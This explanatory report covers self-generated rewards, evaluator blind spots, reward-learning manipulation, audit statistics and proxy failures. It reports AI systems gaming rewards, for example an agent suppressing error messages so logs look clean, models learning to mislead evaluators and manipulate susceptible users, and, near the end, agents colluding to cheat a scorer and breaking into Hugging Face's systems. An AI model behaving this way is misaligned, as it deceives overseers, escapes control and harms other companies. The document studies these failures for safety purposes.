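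A language model that votes on its own answers is an extreme case, because every vote comes from the same source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of error in such votes. Consider a problem with two possible answers, which the model answers correctly with probability ρ, and take the majority of m attempts. The majority may differ from the model's favourite answer by bad luck, but the probability of this is at most

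exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. The favourite answer may also be wrong, and extra attempts do nothing about that.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 80 problems correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 20:

| Attempts per vote | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

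Voting improves the total but can't raise it above 80%, and it does so partly by discarding correct answers to the 20 problems where the leading answer is wrong. The votes don't show which problems those are, because the leading answer gets about 70% of the votes in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong leading answer generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

### Training on the model's own votes

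*Test-time reinforcement learning* turns such votes into a reward without an answer key. The model answers a problem perhaps 32 times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. Related methods reward the model's confidence, for instance by giving more reward when its probabilities for the next word are concentrated on a few options.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that these rewards all push a model towards what it already tended to do. If the majority answer has probability p and the penalty for moving away from the current policy has strength β, the ideal update changes p to

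p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 70% probability rises to 86% and then to 95%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but the probability still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability.

In the example with 100 problems, training would therefore raise accuracy from 62% to 80% and stop there. The model would never again solve the other 20 problems, which it used to solve 30% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure, in which a corrupted consensus reinforces wrong answers.

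He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

With a large set of problems, accuracy eventually falls rather than levelling off. When a model was trained on majority votes over about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first matched or beat that from training on the real answers. Then accuracy fell while the vote-based reward kept rising. Across five kinds of self-generated reward and many settings, nearly all runs eventually declined, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Some rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. One multiplied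 the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers scored lower and the model became very brief. Others averaged the model's uncertainty over the answer, and the model learned to pad its answers with predictable repetition.

The number of problems also matters. In runs of 600 steps, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, but training on 512 or more collapsed. A theory that treats each problem separately can't explain this. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to coupling between problems, since an update made for one also changes the answers to others. In its analysis, collapse has a sharp threshold, and models that start out confident never collapse. However, a model that starts out confidently wrong could stay wrong. Forecasts made from the initial model ranked runs by risk, but they were right no more often than forecasting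 collapse every time, so designers can't rely on them to predict collapse.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on six sets of problems without using the answers, then tested them on the same problems. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 34.3% to 44.8%, but cut another's on a different set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%. Three of the 30 majority-vote runs collapsed before the end, as did 11 of the 30 runs that rewarded confidence. The team's own method makes weaker updates when the vote is split, and it reached 45.3% in the case where majority voting fell to 10.9%. This protects against a wrong answer that wins a split vote by chance, but a wrong answer that nearly every attempt agrees on still gets the full update.

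### Gains that do not come from the reward

Even a lasting rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward was informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also produced a large gain. Neither random rewards nor rewards for wrong answers helped most models from other families. They think Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to work through problems by writing out code, which helped it solve them, and that training made it do this more often whatever the reward.

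He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained on those majority answers. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions still improved. In another test, they trained on six problems separately, rewarding mostly wrong answers each time, and the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training on labels that are nearly all false can therefore improve a benchmark score.

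These findings show that improvement after training is not enough evidence that a new reward works. Someone who compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training would credit the random reward with 21 points. A fairer test is to train identical copies of the model on the new reward, a random reward and the real answers, and measure where the new reward's result falls between the other two.

How long a model lasts under majority-vote training before it collapses may indicate how much ability training can bring out. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that lasted longer also gained more from training on real answers. They recommend using the step at which a model collapses as a test that takes little compute and needs no answer key. But they define that step as the point where the reward's accuracy, measured against the real answers, falls below 1%, so finding it still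 requires the key.

### A judge that reports how sure it is

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them. In the arithmetic game Countdown, He and colleagues rewarded a model based on its own checks of its solutions, which trained it much better than a confidence reward did. The judgments became less accurate at first, as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The weaker of two models succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

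Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a separate judge and pay attention to its probabilities. A judge is *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Their judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, and gives a probability that the final answer is right, without seeing the answer key. They ask each question twice with the options in opposite orders and average the results, because language models tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjust the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), using two numbers fitted to true labels:

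new log-odds = 1.036 × old log-odds − 0.556.

An initial probability of 80% becomes 71%, and 50% becomes 36%. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the judge as calibrated with about a hundred labels, but that figure comes from tests on fixed data. They used 1,024 labelled answers, written by four other models, for the training experiments.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and changed only the reward:

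| Reward | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward run rules out the possibility that training on any reward would have helped. The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key, which is a strong result for a reward computed without one. The experiment doesn't establish that calibration was responsible, because the 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise. On the policy's own answers, the calibrated judge was more accurate than the ordinary judge and had about half the calibration error. Its average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But 100 steps is a short run, and He and colleagues saw some rewards fail only much later.

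The study used one random seed and one small policy, and the researchers' own company makes the judge. The judge is also about 15 times as large as the policy, so the result may simply reflect a strong model teaching a weak one. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as a judge, and Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses does little to reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed.

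### From easy labelled problems to hard unlabelled ones

If people can label easy problems but not hard ones, a judge trained on the easy ones might still be able to assess the hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using mathematics problems graded from level 1 to 5. They trained reward models with human supervision on levels 1 to 3 only, then used them to score solutions to levels 4 and 5. The scores were good enough to pick better solutions from a large set and to train a policy. The researchers could check that the transfer had worked because they had the answers to the hard problems, which people who can label only easy problems would lack.

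The transfer can weaken on problems that the policy mostly fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated their experiment on 1,758 such problems. The calibrated judge, which now also gave partial credit for correct steps, raised MATH500 accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1%, while the answer key raised it to 75.3%. That gap could be noise, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge, and Agnihotri and Kapoor treat the shortfall as real. On average, the judge gave answers to these problems a 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

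A change in the mix of correct and wrong answers explains part of this. On the hard problems, the judge accepted about 65% of correct answers and 9–10% of wrong ones, where accepting means giving a probability above one half. Most answers to these problems were wrong, so out of every 100 answers it accepted about 11 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, which means two in five accepted answers were wrong. With the same error rates on problems where half the answers are correct, only about one in eight accepted answers would be wrong. A calibration fitted to the easier mix therefore overstates the chance that an accepted hard answer is right.

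The judge was also overconfident about computer programs. Of the programs to which it gave a probability above 0.9 of being correct, only 74% were correct, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it can miss unusual inputs on which the code fails. A hundred labelled programs reduced its average calibration error from 14 to 9 percentage points. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose the same remedy for hard mathematics, but this would require true labels for about a hundred problems that are hard to label.

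### People who see only part of what happened

People who compare or approve outputs supply much of the feedback in language-model training, and they rarely see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when an evaluator sees only part of an episode. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and rewards the episode accordingly:

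approval = average true reward of the episodes that the evaluator thinks could lie behind what he or she saw.

Ordinary training from human feedback then maximises average approval.

Suppose a coding agent must get a faulty program running, and the evaluator sees only the log. A working program is worth 10 and a broken one 0. When the log shows an error, the evaluator knows that the program is broken. When the log is clean, the evaluator is 90% sure that the program works, so it gives a clean log an approval score of 9. The agent can try to fix the fault, which succeeds 60% of the time, or leave it in place and add a command that suppresses error messages.

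| Action | Clean log | Average approval | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fix the fault | 60% | 5.4 | 6 |
| Suppress the error message | 100% | 9 | 0 |

Training on approval would favour suppressing the message. The evaluator judges reasonably, because a clean log usually means a working program. That stops being true once training produces an agent that makes logs clean without making the program work.

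Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, and they describe a second failure called *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up true reward to make a good impression. Suppose a quiet repair has a true reward of 10 but leaves an ambiguous log that earns an approval of 6. Printing pages of reassuring detail as well might raise the approval to 9, so the agent learns to print them, even though the time spent reading them lowers the true reward to 9.

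They prove that if the policy with the highest approval isn't also the best one, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with the best policy. The argument is short. For any policy,

approval = true reward + overestimation − underestimation,

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the evaluator rates episodes too high and too low. If a policy gets at least as much approval as the best policy but less true reward, the evaluator must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less.

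Designers who know what the evaluator saw and how the evaluator forms beliefs can account for both when they infer the reward. This sometimes recovers the true reward, but not always. In the example, a clean log earns 9. The designers can explain that score by valuing a working program at 10 and a hidden failure at 0. Values of 9 and 9 explain it equally well, and so do 8 and 18, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 18 = 9. Under the last pair, a hidden failure would be better than a working program. More approval scores for clean logs would not help the designers choose between these pairs, but looking at the program itself would.

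In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a model's programs or its answers to questions about long passages, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. After training, some of the model's faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tried. With more time, people might have caught more errors, but real evaluators also work under time limits.

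Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A random audit of conversations would therefore have found little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence that such training can reward manipulation than of how often this happens with real people.

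### Influencing the process that defines the reward

In all these cases the true objective is fixed and the feedback about it is faulty. When an agent learns its reward while acting, its actions may also affect which reward it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer fixes the child's reward function. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and if it is "doctor", the child gets a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and who wants as much reward as possible, will ask the mother. This is true even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Similarly, a coding agent that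 can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose the one with the lowest standards.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward function it expects to learn. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward function, so asking only reveals it. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed.

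A process can also be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the opposite reward while still playing the same side. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

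An agent may also gain by not asking. In a small simulated grid, a robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The robot had learned that both parents would say "doctor", but only an actual answer could change its reward function. Until it asked, that function was an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's rewards. It went straight to the money without asking and scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own reward. By the doctor's reward it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

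The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default behaviour. In the grid, the default was to go and ask the mother, so the correct reward became whatever she would have said. The robot now gained nothing by avoiding her, and because it could work out her answer, it fetched the stethoscope at once. In a more complex world, the agent would have to estimate an answer that nobody gave, and designers would have to specify in advance what counts as asking and whom to ask.

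This requirement conflicts with the reason for having people correct a reward. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Repairing the reward between training runs reduces the problem if the agent optimises a fixed reward in each run and gains nothing from the next correction. An agent that learns and acts continuously has no separate runs between which to make repairs. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy for people to change.

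## How much harm can pass before a rare check finds it?

People can correct a faulty reward only after they notice the fault. Suppose a company deploys the coding model to change live software, and engineers audit a random 1% of its changes. Even if every audit is correct, many harmful changes will take effect before the engineers audit one.

### The wait for the first catch

Let a be the share of changes that the engineers audit, and m the average number of harmful changes that pass before they catch one. With probability a, they audit the next harmful change and no more pass. With probability 1 − a they miss it, so one harmful change has passed and they are back where they started. Therefore

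m = (1 − a)(1 + m), which gives m = (1 − a)/a.

With a = 0.01, an average of 99 harmful changes pass. Half the time at least 69 pass, and one time in twenty about 300 or more do. Auditing 10% of changes would lower the average to 9, and auditing half would lower it to 1.

The average number of harmful changes that pass before an audit catches one does not depend on how rare they are, but the waiting time does. If one change in 10,000 is harmful and 1% of changes are audited, the first catch comes after an average of 1/(0.01 × 0.0001), or a million changes. Slow audits let more through: if the model makes 100,000 changes a day and an audit takes three days, about 30 more harmful changes pass while the engineers examine the one they picked. An auditor who recognises only half of the harmful changes reduces the effective audit rate to 0.5%, which lets an average of 199 pass.

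A company might tolerate 99 slow web pages, but not 99 deleted databases. If a harmful change is irreversible, the 99% chance that the first one escapes the audit matters most. Auditing the change afterwards would not undo it, so a learner facing such harm would need a mentor it can ask before acting.

### The rule of three

Now suppose the engineers audit 3,000 randomly chosen changes and find no failures. If each change fails with probability f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^3,000. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

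3,000 × f ≈ 3, and f ≈ 1/1,000.

If n audits find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). So 3,000 clean audits cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but rates close to the bound are also plausible. If one change in 3,000 fails, the engineers still have a 37% chance of finding no failures in 3,000 audits, and a million uses would produce about 333 failures. One failure among the 3,000 audits would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

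To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the engineers would need 3 million clean audits, three times the number of uses they want to protect. Even at that failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses would be 63%.

These calculations assume that the audits are a random sample of real use, and that every change carries the same risk independently of the others. Suppose the 3,000 audited changes came from 30 software projects, and the model's fault affects either all of a project's changes or none. The engineers then have about 30 independent observations, and can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of projects are affected. The risk must also stay the same over time. If the company retrained the model after the first 2,900 audits, only the last 100 are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound rises to 3%.

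### How far must a self-driving car be tested?

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

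That is the easiest of the three tests they considered:

| Aim of the test | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

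Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% confidence interval. If the failures are deaths, about 96 people will have died before the measurement is complete. The safer the cars are, the more miles this takes. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, that test would need 215 billion miles.

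Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has come close to the smallest of these numbers. By the end of June 2026, it had counted about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American areas. Those miles do not meet Kalra and Paddock's condition, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. The death counts even though this account does not suggest that the Waymo car was at fault, because the human death rate includes every death regardless of fault.

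At the average American rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The risk was probably not constant either, since the software has presumably changed along the way. The evidence on injuries is much better because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 81% fewer. Extrapolating from injuries to deaths is reasonable, but it means using injuries as a proxy.

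### Looking where failures are likely

Most random checks fall on situations where little is likely to go wrong. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried to target checks better in two simulations. In one, an agent drove a car round a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall, and in the other, an agent controlled a human-like body and failed if it fell over. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent in the second simulation fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall.

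A neural network could learn to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, but a good agent provides almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often. To search for a failure, their method draws many starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

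The same predictions can help estimate how often the agent fails. The method tests each starting condition with a probability proportional to its frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. This minimises the noise in the estimate if the predictions are right. The method then gives less weight to failures in the conditions it oversampled.

For example, suppose 1% of the coding model's tasks involve deleting files and fail 10% of the time, while the rest fail once in 10,000. The method would devote 24% of its tests to file deletion, and each failure there would count for 1/24 as much as in a random sample. A thousand tests would produce about 24 failures instead of one, so the estimate would be much more precise.

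These are the numbers of episodes the two approaches needed in the simulations:

| Task | Random testing | Guided by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, human-like body | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, human-like body | 510,000 | 15,000 |

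The first two rows give medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The gain is smaller for estimation because the method has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the body-controlling agents. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it has failed on and still fail on others.

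The guided search also assumes that weak agents fail in much the same ways as strong ones, and reward hacking can break this assumption. In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues studied, only the larger networks blocked the slip road, so a predictor trained on the smaller ones would have had no examples of this. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, the method rarely tests it, and a small number of tests will then usually underestimate the failure rate. In the guided search's own experiments, the simulator detected every crash and fall automatically, whereas each test of the coding model would need an audit, though far fewer audits might be enough.

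### Forecasting from the riskiest results

A small test can also provide information about failures that don't occur in it. A language model's answers vary, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For a specific answer, they can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when it is far too small to detect by sampling.

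They then ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−log p(n) ≈ c/n^k,

and it finds the constants c and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. That theory gives three possible patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that this one, the Gumbel pattern, is the most plausible here.

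Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. Each time n increases tenfold, the number of zeros in the probability halves, and the forecast continues this pattern:

| One query in | Exceeds an elicitation probability of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

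If the testers had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. By the rule of three, they could then have concluded only that fewer than 3 answers in 1,000 were harmful. With the forecast, they could also predict that 100,000 queries would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

Small risks can also add up without any single query being very dangerous, and Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well.

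The main tests used queries intended to make several Claude models give dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. Each forecast was based on 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some were far off. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

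They also varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power or resisting shutdown. Where no instruction in the small test had made the model favour such an answer, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model acts.

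Forecasts can also guide a deliberate search, which makes this work a successor to the 2018 method. In automated *red-teaming*, one language model writes queries intended to make another misbehave. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate many queries with a weaker model or fewer with a better one. Choosing between them using forecasts from a small trial of both would have been right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often the better one. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

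The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will get after release, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular model answers billions. Each forecast also depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

Forecasting also needs a check that can detect the failure. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for a particular sentence or keyword as a proxy for useful harmful information. If the coding model writes a program with a fault that the automatic check can't detect, the fault's measured elicitation probability is zero in every test, and extrapolating from those tests won't reveal it.

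### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that this gave doctors a reason to suppress them. A recording of the heart shows within a day whether a drug is suppressing the extra beats. Suppression was the proxy for the true objective, survival.

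A small trial described in *Outcome based subgroup analysis* shows how far a proxy, irregular heart rhythms, could diverge from the true objective, survival. Researchers gave 48 patients lorcainide and 47 a placebo. In week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with recordings had severe irregular rhythms, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. But nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular rhythms and noted that they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival. Patients who die are missing from later recordings, so a drug could improve the proxy by killing the patients with the worst rhythms.

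*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that American regulators approved flecainide, a related drug, in 1985 for a sustained, dangerously fast heart rhythm, although safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. It also reports that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that 1,498 patients in the trial received flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or a placebo.

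The drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they also raised mortality. In 1989, an interim analysis found more deaths among patients on the first two drugs than among those on the placebo, and the investigators stopped giving them. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial in 1992 for the same reason.

Doctors could observe the true outcome, since they knew when their heart-attack patients died, but they couldn't see whether a patient would have survived without the drug. Suppose 5% of such patients die within a year without treatment and 8% with it. A doctor who treats 20 of them would expect 1.6 deaths instead of 1, and couldn't detect the difference by examining those cases. Only a trial comparing randomly chosen groups showed that the drugs were killing some of the patients they were supposed to protect. By then, the treatment had already killed patients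 in the trial and possibly others outside it.

Doctors still disagree about how far the result extends. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that most of the patients had recently had a heart attack and that few had undergone procedures to restore blood flow. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and to other kinds of heart disease. This caution may deny some patients a useful drug, but testing that would mean giving the drug to people it might kill.

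### An algorithm that predicted costs

Health systems in the United States use algorithms to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one that affected millions of people. Its designers trained it to predict what a patient's care would cost, as a proxy for the true objective of finding the people who were most ill.

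Sick people usually cost more to treat, so the proxy is reasonable on average. But less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm scored Black patients too low. At any given score, Black patients had more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients.

In this case, the true observations were measures of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs could have found the algorithm accurate and missed the problem. Comparing scores with illness across all patients might also have missed it, because the error depended on race.

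Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%, or 288 more Black patients for every 1,000 places. The choice of label can therefore greatly change who gets help, even when the algorithm predicts that label well. However, the estimate does not measure how much healthier those patients would become.

Designers can fix the algorithm by training it on a measure of illness instead of cost, and they can use existing patients' records if those include such a measure. Retraining can change who gets help next year, but it can't provide the help that people missed while the algorithm ranked them by cost. As with the heart drugs, no single bad outcome would have revealed the fault, because a patient who became seriously ill after being refused extra help might have become ill anyway.

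### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The proxy was the automatic scorer's verdict. The true objective was for the models to complete their assigned tasks within the set limits.

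OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, after working at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat the evaluation between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". They inferred this motive from a short investigation, but it fits the usual pattern of reward hacking.

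The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later, on 20 July. That was a week after the end of the period Greenblatt describes. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

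Of the 1,200 agents, 700 were involved, so a random check of five at the end of the attack would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. This delay therefore wasn't due to too few agents being involved. But the check would have had to take place while the agents were running, and the checker would have had to recognise what the agent was doing.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the underlying behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Calculations of how much harm passes before an audit finds it assume that the first catch ends the harm, but this happens only if somebody acts on it. The investigation found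 that agents had been pursuing the scorer far beyond their tasks. OpenAI could use that finding to change later evaluations and training, but by then the agents had broken into another company's systems.

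## Can a system learn safely when one mistake cannot be undone?

An audit that finds a harmful change can help prevent the next one, and often that is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when it is. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. What matters then is only the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a *high-stakes* situation, a few decisions can do serious or permanent harm before retraining changes anything. A coding model is in a low-stakes situation when it writes practice programs, but in a high-stakes one if it can delete the only copy of a company's customer records.

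Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if all later decisions are good, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before training can take an earlier one into account. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that does what people want. Suppose a bad change to a website costs at most $10 and the model makes 100 changes before each retraining. Ignoring the constant, the limit is $1 million over a million changes, or $1 per change. Over 100 million changes, it falls to 10 cents per change. If one change could cost $10 million, the limit for the first million changes would be $1 trillion, which is no protection at all.

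In low-stakes situations, a system may handle unfamiliar inputs badly for a while, but this is tolerable because retraining on them corrects it before the losses add up. Christiano's argument assumes that designers can work out the true value of each output, which they can't do when R is rarely visible. It also assumes that neural networks trained this way improve about as reliably as simpler systems for which mathematicians have proved a limit on such losses. He considers this reasonable but has no proof.

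Harm can still build up when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a society with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, the situation can get steadily worse even though no single step looks alarming.

### Why a small average regret is not enough

Theories of *online learning*, in which a system must perform well while it learns, usually require only that average regret shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million meets this standard, because its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But a falling average doesn't protect the customer records if any one of those mistakes could destroy them.

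Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so it has a 63% chance of causing one. A longer run with a proportionally smaller risk per step is no safer, as the middle row here shows:

| Risk at each of T steps | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
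| 1/T | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

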